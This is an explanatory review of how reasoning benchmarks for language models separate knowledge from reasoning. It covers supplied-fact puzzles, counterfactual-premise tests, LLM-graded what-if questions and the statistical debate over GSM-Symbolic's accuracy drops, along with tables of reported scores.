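Time Puzzles, the benchmark by Wang and Dong, shows the effect of missing facts most directly because it has two versions of each puzzle. The solver has to find every date that fits a list of clues. An invented example in the same style has three clues: Barack Obama is the American president, it is 29 February, and it is a Monday. The only answer is 29 February 2016. The second version replaces the clue about Obama with a range of dates, from 20 January 2009 to 20 January 2017, so the solver doesn't need to know when he was in office.

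The 600 puzzles include 100 for each number of correct dates from one to six. An answer counts only if it lists all the correct dates and no others. The table shows the percentage of puzzles that four models released in 2025 solved without tools.

| Model | Facts left out | Dates spelled out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3 | 84.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2 | 63.0 |
| GPT-5-nano | 15.8 | 60.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 9.3 | 41.8 |

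All four models gained about 28 points or more. GPT-5-nano gained the most, which cut GPT-4.1's lead over it from 19 points to 3. Most of that lead therefore came from knowing the facts rather than from reasoning better about dates. GPT-5 remained more than 20 points ahead of both, and the missing facts cannot explain that lead.

On a new set of 600 puzzles, GPT-5's scores were lower than on the earlier set, by about five points without the dates and four points with them. The gap between the two versions stayed at about 30 points, so it was more stable than either score.

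The gap may slightly overstate the role of memory. For example, some clues give a Chinese zodiac animal, and a solver who knows one Year of the Dragon can work out the others by counting in twelves. Spelling out the years removes the need for that calculation as well as the need to recall the fact.

Wang and Dong also gave models web search on half of the puzzles. Search consistently improved accuracy, but the models nearly always did better with the dates spelled out, even though every event was easy to look up. A score with search therefore measures something different from a score with the facts supplied, because it depends on choosing what to look up, finding it and connecting it to the other clues. For GPT-5, a tool for running code lowered accuracy on the puzzles without dates. From a check of 30 puzzles, in which one of the researchers used a web browser, they estimated human accuracy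 at 80%.

### Is using knowledge part of reasoning?

Ma and colleagues want to keep knowledge out of reasoning tests as far as possible, because a model may answer a knowledge-dependent question correctly from memory rather than by reasoning. Gu and colleagues add that a company that wants a model to work with its private records needs to know how well the model reasons about people and products it has never encountered.

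Questions that depend on supplied text can also lose their value over time. The builders of MuSiQue, a 2021 benchmark, designed its questions so that models could not answer them without the accompanying documents. Gu and colleagues cite a later result in which Llama 3.3 70B scored over 26 on these questions without any documents. (The score is F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, on a scale from 0 to 100.)

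This position assumes that reasoning and factual memory can be separated. *Knowledgeless Language Models* (2026) provides some support for that assumption. It describes models trained on text without the cues that identify particular people and places. When given the relevant evidence, these models did better than ordinary ones at checking facts, by up to 7.8 points on one benchmark. But the models were small, and deciding whether a text supports a claim usually takes less reasoning than solving a Time Puzzle.

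Geva and colleagues take the opposite view. They argue that real-life questions rarely state the steps needed to answer them, and that working out what one needs to know is a large part of answering. When they trained a model to break questions into steps, it produced well-formed plans that were often wrong for the question. Its plan for deciding whether a lifeboat could rescue people in the Hooke Sea was to compare the depth of the sea with how deep a lifeboat can dive. Looking up those two facts would not have fixed the plan, and a test that supplied the relevant facts would have hidden the mistake.

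Knowledge can also guide reasoning without providing the answer. In one of Gu and colleagues' tasks, a model has to reach a target page by following links from another page. They built two versions of the same network, one with real names and one with invented names of the same type, so that Geoffrey Hinton became Caleb Ardent. Models reached the target more often with real names, even when they could read every page they visited. On the way to a page about Brussels, one model reasoned that Ghent is in Belgium and probably links to related pages. That is a sensible guess, but a model can't make it when the names are invented.

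Geva and colleagues are right that choosing the relevant fact is part of reasoning, but remembering that fact is a separate skill, and a single score on questions that need outside knowledge combines the two. A solver who thinks to compare Aristotle's lifetime with the date the laptop was invented, but gets the laptop's century wrong, has reasoned well. A benchmark should be able to give credit for that, which requires scoring reasoning separately from recall.

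### Running the items both ways

The best remedy is to test models on the same questions with and without the necessary facts supplied. The builder lists the facts each question requires and adds them in plain sentences, keeping the original wording and scoring the same. For the question about Louis XIV, the builder would add his father's name and the two dates, but would not mention subtracting one date from the other.

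The added facts can still reveal which comparison to make. To test whether a model can work that out itself, the builder can run a third version that mixes the relevant facts with similar but irrelevant ones, such as the dates of other French kings. If a model does well with only the relevant facts and badly with the mixture, it probably has trouble selecting the facts it needs, although the longer text may also contribute.

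It also helps to test separately whether models know each background fact. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (2026), which tests models on puzzles from the International Linguistics Olympiad, turns background facts about each puzzle's language into multiple-choice questions. Accuracy on these questions was only weakly related to success on the puzzles, which suggests that the better models did not score higher mainly because they knew the languages. The researchers also removed the language's name and the background information from the puzzles to see how the scores changed.

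The main comparison can have four outcomes.

| Facts left out | Facts supplied | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | High | The model lacks the facts or fails to bring them to mind |
| Low | Low | The reasoning fails, or the items are faulty |
| High | High | The model knows the facts and reasons well, or remembers the answers |
| High | Lower | The added text distracts or misleads the model |

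When a model's accuracy is low without the facts and high with them, separate questions about those facts help to find the cause. If the model gets them wrong, it lacks the facts, and only then is the problem purely one of knowledge. If it gets them right, it knows the facts but did not think of using them, or could not recall them in that setting. GPT-5-nano shows this gap in accuracy on Time Puzzles, but without separate questions about the events, its results don't show which problem it had.

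If accuracy is low in both versions, more knowledge won't help. Before blaming the model's reasoning, the builder should check the answer key and the length of the added text. *CL-bench* (2026) supplies all the new knowledge its 1,899 tasks require, yet the best model tested, GPT-5.1, solved only 23.7% of them. Learning and applying unfamiliar material is hard in itself, so such a score should not be taken as a measure of reasoning from a few stated facts.

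A model with high accuracy in both versions may have remembered the answers instead of working them out. Gu and colleagues tested for this by replacing the real names in their questions with invented ones. Without documents, models had F1 scores of about 20 with the real names and almost zero with the invented ones. Given the necessary documents and some irrelevant ones, models did as well or better with the invented names, so they could evidently follow the reasoning without recognising the names.

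Gu and colleagues suggest that the real names sometimes hurt performance because remembered facts interfered with reading the documents. The same interference could explain why a model does worse when given the facts. A mistake in the added text could have the same effect, so the builder should read the items whose answers changed from right to wrong. The average score can hide these items, because a 20-point gain may combine 25 points of new correct answers with 5 points of new mistakes.

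## Asking models to reason from a hypothetical premise

Benchmark builders can keep a model from recalling an answer by replacing real names with invented ones, or by keeping the real names and changing a fact. Any current model can identify Mount Everest as the world's highest mountain. In *IfQA*, Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2023) ask which mountain would be the highest if movement of the earth's crust lowered Everest by 300 metres. Everest would drop from 8,848 metres to 8,548, below K2 at 8,611, so the answer is K2.

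The sinking of Everest is a hypothetical premise, an assumption the solver must reason from whether or not it is true. Researchers call a premise counterfactual if it contradicts the facts. Benchmark builders like counterfactual premises because a model that only recalls the remembered answer will get the question wrong.

### What a premise tests

The solver has to accept the unlikely premise that Everest sinks, set aside Everest's real height while keeping K2's, and work out what follows, which here takes a subtraction and a comparison. A wrong answer can come from a failure at any of these steps or from not knowing K2's height. Stating both heights in the question would rule out that last cause.

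The hardest part is often deciding which facts about the real world still hold under the premise. A movement of the crust that lowers Everest by 300 metres might lower other mountains too, and the question doesn't rule this out. Most readers assume that anything the premise doesn't mention stays the same, and the answer key depends on that assumption. A builder can avoid the problem by inventing a world and stating all its rules, as KOR-Bench does, but then the question is no longer about the real world.

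The size of the change also matters. Everest is 237 metres higher than K2, so it would still be the highest mountain if it were 200 metres lower, but not if it were 300 metres lower. Using both versions detects models that ignore the premise, which fail the 300-metre version, and models that name the runner-up whenever a premise lowers the leader, which fail the 200-metre version.

### Familiar tasks with altered rules

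Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, change the rules of whole tasks. They treat a task as a function f_w(x), where x is the input and w is the conditions under which the solver works. Changing w changes the correct output for the same input, while the general procedure stays the same. A model that has learned the procedure should do about as well under the new conditions as under the usual ones.

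"Reasoning or Reciting?" altered 11 tasks so that the model had to reason from a hypothetical premise. In one, the model had to predict the output of programs in an invented language identical to Python except that it counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. In another, it had to judge whether chess openings were legal if the knights and bishops swapped starting positions.

The simplest task was adding two-digit numbers in bases other than ten. In base 9, "10" stands for nine. To add 27 and 35, the solver adds 7 and 5 to get twelve, which is one nine and three units, so it writes 3 and carries 1. The answer is 63, whereas in base ten it would be 62. Sums without a carry, such as 23 + 41, have the same digits in both bases, so a builder has to leave them out.

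A model might fail such sums because it hasn't understood the instruction. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a much simpler question to each task, whose answer also depends on the altered rule. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. In base 9, for example, 20 comes after 18. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy in percent on this check and on the sums, where it had to reason step by step.

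| Base | Next number | Sums, no examples | Sums, 16 worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98.0 | 60.2 | 99.9 |
| 9 | 90.0 | 38.6 | 88.4 |
| 10 | 100.0 | 98.2 | 99.9 |
| 11 | 91.0 | 56.5 | 86.9 |
| 16 | 100.0 | 74.0 | 88.7 |

In base 9, GPT-4 passed the check 90% of the time but got fewer than 40% of the sums right, so misunderstanding the premise explains only a small part of the drop. Its accuracy fell from 73.5% to 24.8% on the programs and from 87.8% to 53.6% on the chess openings, where guessing gives 50%. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models relied partly on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions.

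The models also had trouble setting their beliefs aside. On a set of logic problems, Wu and colleagues asked each model whether it considered the premises and the conclusion true in reality. The models judged the arguments correctly more often when the right verdict matched their belief about the conclusion, which suggests that they sometimes judged only the conclusion.

One objection is that altered tasks may be harder for anyone. Wu and colleagues concede that base 11 has an extra digit and that sums in base 9 are longer on average. *On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) later strengthened the objection by breaking such questions into their causal parts. In base 10, adding 14 and 57 takes one operation and gives 71. For base 8, the study's breakdown also includes converting the numbers to base 10 and converting the sum back, which gives 73. A solver can add directly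 in base 8, but one trained in base 10 may well take the longer route.

Wu and colleagues suggest that people might do worse on the altered tasks under time pressure but could manage them with enough time to reason and revise. This is plausible for base 9, but they did not test people, so it is unknown how much of GPT-4's 60-point drop is specific to language models.

Among the other bases, GPT-4 did better in 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in 9 and 11, which are closer to ten. Inherent difficulty alone can't explain this, because base 16 needs six extra digits and so should be harder than base 11. Familiarity is a better explanation, although it would help people too.

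With 16 worked examples, GPT-4's accuracy on base-9 addition rose from 38.6% to 88.4%. It could evidently do most of these additions, but often failed to when given only the instruction.

These results are for models from early 2023. The 2026 results below come from other benchmarks, so they don't show how newer models would do on the same 11 tasks.

### Premises with one correct answer

The Everest question comes from a set of more than 3,800 questions that paid workers wrote about Wikipedia passages. A program first picked passages containing words such as "because" or "originally", since these made it easier to imagine how events could have gone differently. Other workers then checked the questions and answers. About 89% of the questions have only one accepted answer, so scoring them is simple.

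Many of the questions require less reasoning than the one about Everest. For 75.1% of the questions, the answer is a phrase from the passage. One question asks when the Tokyo Olympics would have started if Covid-19 had not spread rapidly across the globe. The answer is the original date, 24 July 2020, which the passage states. The premise rules out the actual start date, but a model that has memorized the original date can answer without further reasoning.

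Another question is which team LeBron James would have played for in the 2018–19 season if he had not been traded to the Los Angeles Lakers. The listed answer is the Cleveland Cavaliers, his previous team. But according to the passage, he had already opted out of his contract there and could sign with anyone. The question has a single answer only because its writer assumed he would otherwise have stayed in Cleveland.

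The workers also tended to copy the examples they saw. After reading a question about a football club that doubled a donation, they were inclined to write similar ones, such as how many cash machines a bank would have if it doubled their number. Yu and colleagues therefore varied the combinations of examples they showed. Without this kind of precaution, questions written one at a time can end up nearly as uniform as questions generated from a template.

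In 2023, GPT-3 matched the answer key on 27.4% of the questions when it reasoned step by step, and a system that was trained on the benchmark and could search Wikipedia matched it on 36.2%. In *The Illusion of What If* (2026), Wang, Du and colleagues tested six recent models, which scored between 89.7% and 93.0%. Some of the improvement may be due to contamination, because the questions have been public since 2023. The benchmark also no longer separates the best models well. Its standard test set has about 700 questions, so each score has a standard error of about one percentage point.

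The same six models scored between 76.7% and 85.7% on *CounterBench* (2025), whose questions specify a causal structure and have a definite answer. The older GPT-4o had averaged 89.8% with a reasoning method developed for that benchmark. The prompts probably differed between the two evaluations, so a newer model's lower score doesn't mean that it reasons worse.

For *MenatQA* (Wei, Su and colleagues, 2023), annotators wrote 548 questions whose premises contradict an accompanying text, for example by moving an event to another year. One asks who was chief executive of Twitter from March 2011 to July 2022 if Jack Dorsey stepped down in November 2022. According to the text, Dorsey stepped down in November 2021 and Parag Agrawal replaced him.

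The premise delays Dorsey's departure by a year. The solver has to ignore the real date of his departure and also that of Agrawal's appointment, because Agrawal took over when Dorsey left. July 2022 is then four months before the departure, so Dorsey is still chief executive at the end of the period. The answer key lists Jack Dorsey.

That answer is correct only if Dorsey was already chief executive in March 2011. But according to the text, he rejoined the company that month to run product development, and in reality Dick Costolo was chief executive until 2015. A model that applies the premise correctly and reads the text carefully would reject the listed answer and lose the point. The builder could fix the question by asking only about March 2022. The answer would then be Agrawal without the premise and Dorsey with it, regardless of who ran the company in 2011.

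GPT-3.5 Turbo matched the answer key on 27.7% of these questions. If other keys have similar faults, some of the answers marked wrong may have been correct.

*TIME* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) automates the writing of questions with a hypothetical premise. A language model adds a premise with a changed date to an existing question, and a program checks whether the original answer still holds. If it doesn't, the correct response becomes "There is no answer".

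One set of instructions covers premises that change the answer, and another covers premises that leave it the same. An example of the second kind asks who might have worked as a Catholic priest before 25 April 1830 if Alexandre da Sagrada Família worked as one in 1815. The answer is Alexandre da Sagrada Família with or without the premise. A model can therefore answer correctly by ignoring the premise or by copying the name from it.

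Questions whose premise leaves the answer unchanged, such as the one in which Everest is only 200 metres lower, are useful as a control. If every premise changed the answer, a model could do well by always rejecting the familiar answer. But the two kinds of question need separate scores. If each made up half of the test, a model that ignored every premise would score 50%, and so would a model that always responded that there is no answer. Wei and colleagues report a single score for both kinds. On questions built from Wikidata, DeepSeek-R1 scored 55.7 out of 100 and o3-mini scored 52.1. These scores can't be used to tell how often either model applied the premise.

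### Open what-if questions

Wang and colleagues built WhatIfBench from questions like "What would have happened if smartphones had never caught on?" People who ask such questions want more than a one-word answer, and good answers can differ. One might discuss slower growth of the mobile internet, and another the devices people would have carried instead.

The 611 candidate questions came from xkcd's *What If*, which answers absurd hypothetical questions with real science, and from Worldbuilding Stack Exchange, AlternateHistory and Quora. Each question needed a clear premise, enough context, and an answer that involved a chain of causes and effects. Reviewers rejected 64% of the candidates and kept 220. Nearly three-fifths of those needed revision first, so the questions are authentic in origin, but their wording is often not the asker's. Of the questions kept, 113 concern science and technology,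 79 concern history and society, and 28 mix the two.

With no single correct answer, Wang and colleagues score the explanation instead. GPT-5.4 first divides an answer into separate claims and draws a graph of how they are connected. For each causal link in the graph, it then judges whether the answer explicitly supports that link. The process score is

P = supported causal links / all causal links in the graph

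GPT-5.4 also rates the answer from 1 to 10 on each of several criteria written for that question. With n criteria and ratings s₁ to sₙ, the rubric score is

R = (s₁ + … + sₙ) / 10n

The final score is the average of the two, as a percentage. The table shows the results next to the same models' scores on the two benchmarks with definite answers.

| Model | Process | Rubric | Final | IfQA | CounterBench |
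|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 65.9 | 63.3 | 64.6 | 92.6 | 83.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 63.4 | 54.8 | 59.1 | 91.9 | 80.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 60.4 | 52.2 | 56.3 | 90.0 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 55.8 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 90.4 | 85.7 |
| Qwen3-Max | 58.1 | 46.5 | 52.3 | 93.0 | 76.7 |
| GLM-5.1 | 54.1 | 49.9 | 52.0 | 89.7 | 80.0 |

GPT-5.5's 64.62% is the average mark for its explanations, not the share of questions it answered correctly, so it can't be compared directly with the model's 92.6% on IfQA. Answers that merely restated the question still scored 6.04%, mostly because the lowest possible rating is 1 out of 10.

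Wang and colleagues also examined the errors in answers that scored below 60. Depending on the model, 49% to 70% of these answers had gaps in the causal chain, and 15% to 39% strayed from the premise. The models were apparently better at accepting a premise than at working out its consequences. The error labels come from the same automatic scoring, so they share any faults it has.

Models rank on WhatIfBench much as they do on a general index of AI ability, with a correlation of 0.94. The correlation is 0.09 for IfQA and 0.37 for CounterBench. All three figures are imprecise because they are based on only six models. The close match might mean that WhatIfBench measures something important, but it could also mean that the benchmark mostly measures general ability and not hypothetical reasoning in particular.

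### Can a model grade the explanations?

GPT-5.4 judged all the answers and could have favoured GPT-5.5, the top scorer, because the two belong to the same family. To check for this, Wang and colleagues repeated the scoring with Claude Sonnet 5. The ranking stayed the same, and the final scores changed by 0.63 points on average. GPT-5.5's score rose from 64.6 to 65.1, while Claude Opus 4.7's fell from 59.1 to 58.9. Favouritism is therefore unlikely to explain GPT-5.5's lead.

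Both judges used the same criteria, so their agreement does not show that the criteria are sound. The judges also agree with people less closely than people agree with one another. GPT-5.4's final scores differed from human scores by 5.9 points on average, compared with 3.7 points between human raters. Averaging over 220 questions largely cancels random errors of that size, but it would not remove a consistent preference for a certain style of answer.

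Answers were limited to 4,096 tokens, or roughly 3,000 words. The limit seems to have made little difference to GPT-5.5, which scored 65.2 when told to write more and 65.6 when told to write less, but Wang and colleagues ran this check on no other model. If hidden reasoning counts toward the limit, a model that reasons at length could run out of tokens before finishing its answer.

The criteria sometimes include requirements that aren't in the question. One question is what would have happened if the United States had had female combat pilots in the Second World War. The published sample answer predicts a modest military benefit and a much larger social effect, through earlier recognition of women as veterans and a stronger women's movement. It was rated 3, 5, 6, 6 and 5 on the five criteria, for a rubric score of 50%.

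The 3 was for failing to explain what earlier change could have led the military to accept women in combat. People who discuss alternate history usually expect such an explanation, but the question gives the policy as a premise, and the model had only been told to answer carefully and directly. Without that criterion, the score would be 22 out of 40, or 55%. The answer also lost marks for not comparing the American pilots with Soviet women who flew in combat. That comparison would improve an essay, but omitting it is not a mistake in reasoning from the premise.

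The way a model writes also affects its process score. With the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 scored 72.8% on science and technology and 57.4% on history and society. Wang and colleagues found this pattern across the models and attribute it to the more stable mechanisms in science. But with a prompt designed for causal reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored 64.0% on science and 68.3% on history. The difference between the subjects evidently depends in part on how explicitly the model states its reasoning.

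The judge's strictness also lowers the process scores. Its instructions are to be "adversarially strict" and to reject a link by default. It accepted 54% to 66% of the causal links in an average answer, depending on the model. People who audited the graphs accepted more than 93% of the causal relations. The two checks may have applied different standards, but a rejected link is not always a flaw in the model's reasoning.

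The process score doesn't measure truth, which is its most serious limit. The judge checks whether the answer's own text supports a link, and it may not use outside knowledge to fill a gap. Suppose an answer says that the Moon's disappearance would make the tides stronger, and that the stronger tides would flood the world's ports. Both links would count as supported because the answer states them explicitly. In reality, the tides would become weaker, because only the Sun's pull would remain. An answer that correctly predicts weaker tides but leaves the reader to infer the cause could score lower.

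The rubric can catch such errors if its criteria cover the relevant science and the judge detects the mistake. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish whether the causal links hold in the real world. Subject experts could check a sample of them, for example whether removing the Moon would strengthen the tides. This is feasible for physics questions, but many questions about alternate history have no established answer.

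## Interpreting a fall in accuracy on changed questions

Researchers can make a small change to a familiar question, such as replacing its names and numbers, and see whether a model still gets it right. If accuracy falls, the model may have memorised the original. But the fall may also be due to harder arithmetic, unclear new wording, or chance.

The best-known dispute of this kind is about GSM-Symbolic, the 5,000 variants that Mirzadeh and colleagues generated from 100 GSM8K questions in 2024.

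### The GSM-Symbolic results

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested 25 models, from small open ones to OpenAI's o1-preview, which was then among the strongest. They divided the variants into 50 sets with one variant of every template, so each set was a new version of the same 100-question test. By their published averages, 22 of the 25 scored lower on the variants than on the original questions.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers for five of the models. "Instruct" marks a version with extra training in following instructions.

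| Model | Originals | Variants | One clause added | Two clauses added | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini Instruct | 88.0 | 82.1 | 64.8 | 44.8 | 22.4 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 94.3 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

Changing only the names left accuracy close to its original level. Changing only the numbers lowered it more, and changing both lowered it further. Adding clauses that affected the answer greatly reduced the small models' accuracy but barely changed o1-preview's.

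The irrelevant clauses in GSM-NoOp lowered every model's accuracy. In the question about Oliver's kiwis, o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185 instead of 190. In another question, Liam buys school supplies that now cost $291 in total, and the irrelevant clause is that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview subtracted 10% and answered $261.90.

Mirzadeh and colleagues define logical reasoning as using logical steps to reach a new goal, which excludes repeating steps seen before. They hypothesise that the models of the time could not do this and instead imitated solution steps from their training data. A claim this general is hard to reconcile with o1-preview's results on questions with added clauses.

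They also found it striking that scores varied so much between the 50 sets, since every set requires the same steps. Gemma 2 9B's scores on its best and worst sets differed by more than 12 points. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2024) object that some variation is inevitable, because even a solver who always picks the right steps will sometimes miscalculate.

A simple calculation supports them. If Gemma 2 9B had an independent 79.1% chance of solving each question, its scores on sets of 100 questions would have a standard deviation of √(0.791 × 0.209 / 100), or 4.1 points. The best and worst scores across 50 sets would typically be about 18 points apart. The measured standard deviation was only 3.0 points.

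Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that the variation grew when they added clauses to the questions, and took this as a sign that matching patterns had become harder. But Ivanova and colleagues point out that variation is greatest when accuracy is near 50%. A model whose accuracy falls from 90% towards 50% will have more variable scores for that reason alone.

### Why variants are not independent observations

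Gemma 2 9B's scores varied less than the calculation predicts because variants of the same template are not independent. A model that solves one version of the phone-call question will probably solve most of the others, so the fiftieth version adds little information.

The effective sample size is the number of independent questions that would carry the same information. With n templates, m variants of each, and a correlation of ρ between results on variants of the same template, it is

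effective sample size = nm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

If the correlation ρ is 0, every variant counts as a separate question. If ρ is 1, all variants of a template give the same result, so the effective sample size is the number of templates. With 100 templates, 50 variants of each and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is 5,000 / 25.5, or about 196.

A correlation of 0.5 is realistic. Every set contains one variant of each template, so a correlation of ρ multiplies the variance between sets by 1 − ρ. For Gemma 2 9B, (3.0 / 4.1)² is about 0.54, so ρ is about 0.46.

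For a model with 80% accuracy, the standard error would be 0.6 points with 5,000 independent questions, but it is 2.9 points with an effective sample size of 196. Generating more variants would hardly reduce it, because 100 templates with this correlation have an effective sample size of at most 200. More templates would reduce it much further. With 500 templates and 10 variants of each, the total is still 5,000 questions, but the effective sample size is about 909.

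The comparison with the originals is also limited because there are only 100 of them. Researchers can reduce the uncertainty by comparing each original with its own variants, which removes the differences in difficulty between templates. Even so, if ρ is 0.5, a fall must exceed about 5.6 points for a model with 80% accuracy, or 7 points for one with 50%, to be significant at the 95% level.

Mirzadeh and colleagues treated each model's score on the original questions as exact when they tested for significance, and found that nearly all the changes they examined were significant. Ivanova and colleagues allowed for uncertainty in both scores and found that only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. They had no results for individual questions, so they couldn't pair originals with variants, and their test could have missed some real changes.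 They also tested seven models jointly, chosen to be less closely related, and found some evidence of a general fall.

Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under those assumptions, but reject the assumptions. They argue that a solver who understands a question will still get it right when the names change, so average accuracy is the wrong thing to test. Gemma 2 9B sometimes failed renamed versions of questions it had answered correctly. This is good evidence of inconsistency, and arithmetic is an unlikely cause because the numbers were the same. It isn't evidence that the model had memorised the originals, because an inconsistent model will also solve some variants of questions it originally got wrong.

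### A reanalysis with a difficulty for each template

To settle whether the falls were real, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (*The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, 2026) reran the test on 20 of the 25 models and kept the result for every question. They left out OpenAI's four models and one they could not run. The 20 models have between 2 and 27 billion parameters.

For each language model, they fitted a mixed-effects model, a statistical model that gives every template its own difficulty:

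log(p / (1 − p)) = a + uₜ + bV

Here p is the chance of a correct answer, a is the model's general level, and uₜ is higher for easier templates. V is 0 for an original question and 1 for a variant, so b is the effect of being a variant. To measure the uncertainty in b, they refitted the equation 2,000 times, each time on 100 templates drawn at random with replacement, keeping each template's questions together.

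Accuracy changed significantly for eight of the 20 models, and all eight did worse on the variants. An earlier method, which fitted the statistical model only once, had found a significant change for two more, but the fit had failed for one of them.

Testing 20 models at the 5% significance level produces one false positive on average even if nothing has changed. After Długosz and colleagues corrected for this, only Phi-2 still showed a significant fall in accuracy, from 60.0% to 39.7%.

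A modest general fall fits the results better than no fall in the other 19 models. Eight results were significant, far more than the one expected by chance, and 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants. The average fall was 5.3 points, and a test with 100 originals is likely to miss a fall of about that size in a single model. The 19 lower scores are not 19 independent confirmations, because all the models answered the same questions and many belong to the same families.

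The new scores also cast doubt on some of the original ones. Mirzadeh and colleagues report exactly the same figures for several base models as for their instruct versions, including the standard deviations. Gemma 7B appeared to fall from 50.0% to 25.6%, the score also listed for its instruct version, but in the new test it went from 48.0% to 47.7%. Llama 3 8B appeared to improve from 61.0% to 74.6%, also the score listed for its instruct version, but in the new test it fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

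Długosz and colleagues suggest that model updates are the main cause of such differences. A copying mistake seems more likely, because the largest differences all involve models with duplicated figures. Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B are also two of the four models for which Ivanova and colleagues found a significant change.

### How much of the fall is due to larger numbers

Sophie's original numbers fall outside the ranges in her template, and Długosz and colleagues found that this was part of a general pattern. They compared the distributions of whole numbers written as digits in the original questions and in the variants. At the value where the distributions differ most, the share of numbers below that value is 12 percentage points lower in the variants than in the originals.

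They then gave each question a digit load, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of its numbers:

digit load = Σ log₁₀ n

Each extra digit adds about 1 to the load. The original question, about Sophie, has the numbers 31, 8, 9 and 62, which give a load of 5.1. In one variant, Valeria has 71 blocks, 47 stuffed animals and 30 rings, and the total is 238, which gives a load of 7.4. Mistral 7B Instruct added the first three numbers and got 158 instead of 148, then subtracted 238 from the result and answered that the question was faulty.

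Długosz and colleagues added the digit load to their statistical model to see whether variants were still harder than originals with the same load. The table shows the eight language models whose accuracy had changed significantly. Each p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if being a variant had no effect. The p-values are not corrected for multiple tests.

| Model | Originals (%) | Variants (%) | p | p with digit load controlled |
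|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 60.0 | 39.7 | < 0.001 | < 0.001 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.0 | 61.1 | 0.024 | 0.013 |
| Llama 3 8B | 55.0 | 47.4 | 0.026 | 0.013 |
| Mathstral 7B | 82.0 | 75.1 | 0.042 | 0.046 |
| Gemma 2B | 19.0 | 12.0 | 0.030 | 0.081 |
| Gemma 7B Instruct | 31.0 | 22.8 | 0.043 | 0.133 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 36.0 | 27.5 | 0.025 | 0.207 |
| Phi-3.5-mini Instruct | 87.0 | 79.4 | 0.013 | 0.239 |

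Four of the eight changes remained significant, and again only Phi-2's did after correction for multiple tests. In the other four models, the estimated effect of being a variant shrank by roughly a fifth (Gemma 2B) to a half (Phi-3.5-mini), so the loss of significance does not necessarily mean that the change has been explained. Larger numbers seem to explain part of the fall in some models and little of it in others.

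Ivanova and colleagues reached a similar estimate for Phi-3.5-mini by testing it on plain addition. They predicted that it would do all the sums correctly 82.1% of the time with the number ranges in Sophie's template, and 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original numbers. For Llama 3 8B Instruct, the difference was only 0.8 points. These estimates cover a single template.

Mirzadeh and colleagues argued that arithmetic errors did not explain the fall in accuracy. They checked the calculations in the answers of Gemma 2 9B Instruct and found 98.9% correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. This small difference grows over several steps. If a question takes four calculations, the chance of getting them all right is 95.7% at the GSM8K rate and 93.4% at the variants' rate. That difference would account for about 2 points of this model's 8-point fall.

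The argument is much stronger for the questions with two added clauses, where 97.1% of the calculations were correct. Even with six calculations per question, arithmetic errors alone would lower the model's accuracy only to 84%, but it scored 41.8%. Most of that fall must have another cause, such as choosing the wrong steps.

Długosz and colleagues also had the eight models write short programs, so that a computer did the arithmetic. Phi-2 then solved 63.0% of the originals and 66.6% of the variants, so its 20-point fall disappeared. Phi-3.5-mini's accuracy still fell, from 81.0% to 76.6%, but the result was barely significant before correction and not significant after it. With a more structured version of the program format, no model's accuracy changed significantly. Writing a program removes the arithmetic, but it also changes the form of the answer, which may prevent a model from repeating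 a memorised solution.

### Irrelevant clauses that may not be irrelevant

The statistical criticism doesn't apply to GSM-NoOp. Ivanova and colleagues found that every model did significantly worse on it, and GPT-4o's fall of more than 30 points is too large for chance or slightly larger numbers in the questions to explain.

Accuracy may instead have fallen because the added clauses were ambiguous. People rarely mention a detail for no reason, so a solver who reads that five kiwis were small may assume that those kiwis shouldn't be counted.

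In March 2026, researchers repeated the test with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the version of GPT-4o that was current when the original study appeared. Mirzadeh and colleagues had not released the GSM-NoOp questions, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote new irrelevant clauses for 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, using the published examples as a guide. Removing malformed questions left 945, on which accuracy fell about as much as in the original study.

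The researchers then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each of the 945 clauses was truly irrelevant, and it approved only 117. One approved clause offers a discount on orders of 50 or more anchors, but the question is about a smaller order. In one rejected clause, officials review three of a basketball player's baskets and count them as two-pointers instead of three-pointers, which could easily change the number of points. On the 117 approved questions, the three models' accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of the drops was statistically distinguishable from zero.

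GPT-4o's result is the most informative because the model was the same in 2024 and 2026, so progress in AI can't explain why its accuracy no longer fell. The difference must have come from the content of the clauses.

With 117 questions and accuracy near 95%, the standard error is about 2 points, so the test could have missed a fall of 3 or 4 points but not one of 30.

A bigger concern is that the auditors disagreed about which clauses were irrelevant. GPT-5.5 approved 12% of the clauses, while Claude Opus 4.6 approved 36% of the same clauses, and their agreement was low (κ = 0.32). Much of this disagreement comes from GPT-5.5 being stricter. Even if Opus had approved every clause that GPT-5.5 approved, κ would have been only about 0.40. The losses were also indistinguishable from zero on the larger set that Opus approved.

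The audit may also have removed the clauses that are hardest to ignore, whether or not they were ambiguous, because a language model misled by a clause is likely to call it relevant. The 117 approved questions would then be an easy test of ignoring distractions, and good scores on them would reveal little about performance on the rejected ones.

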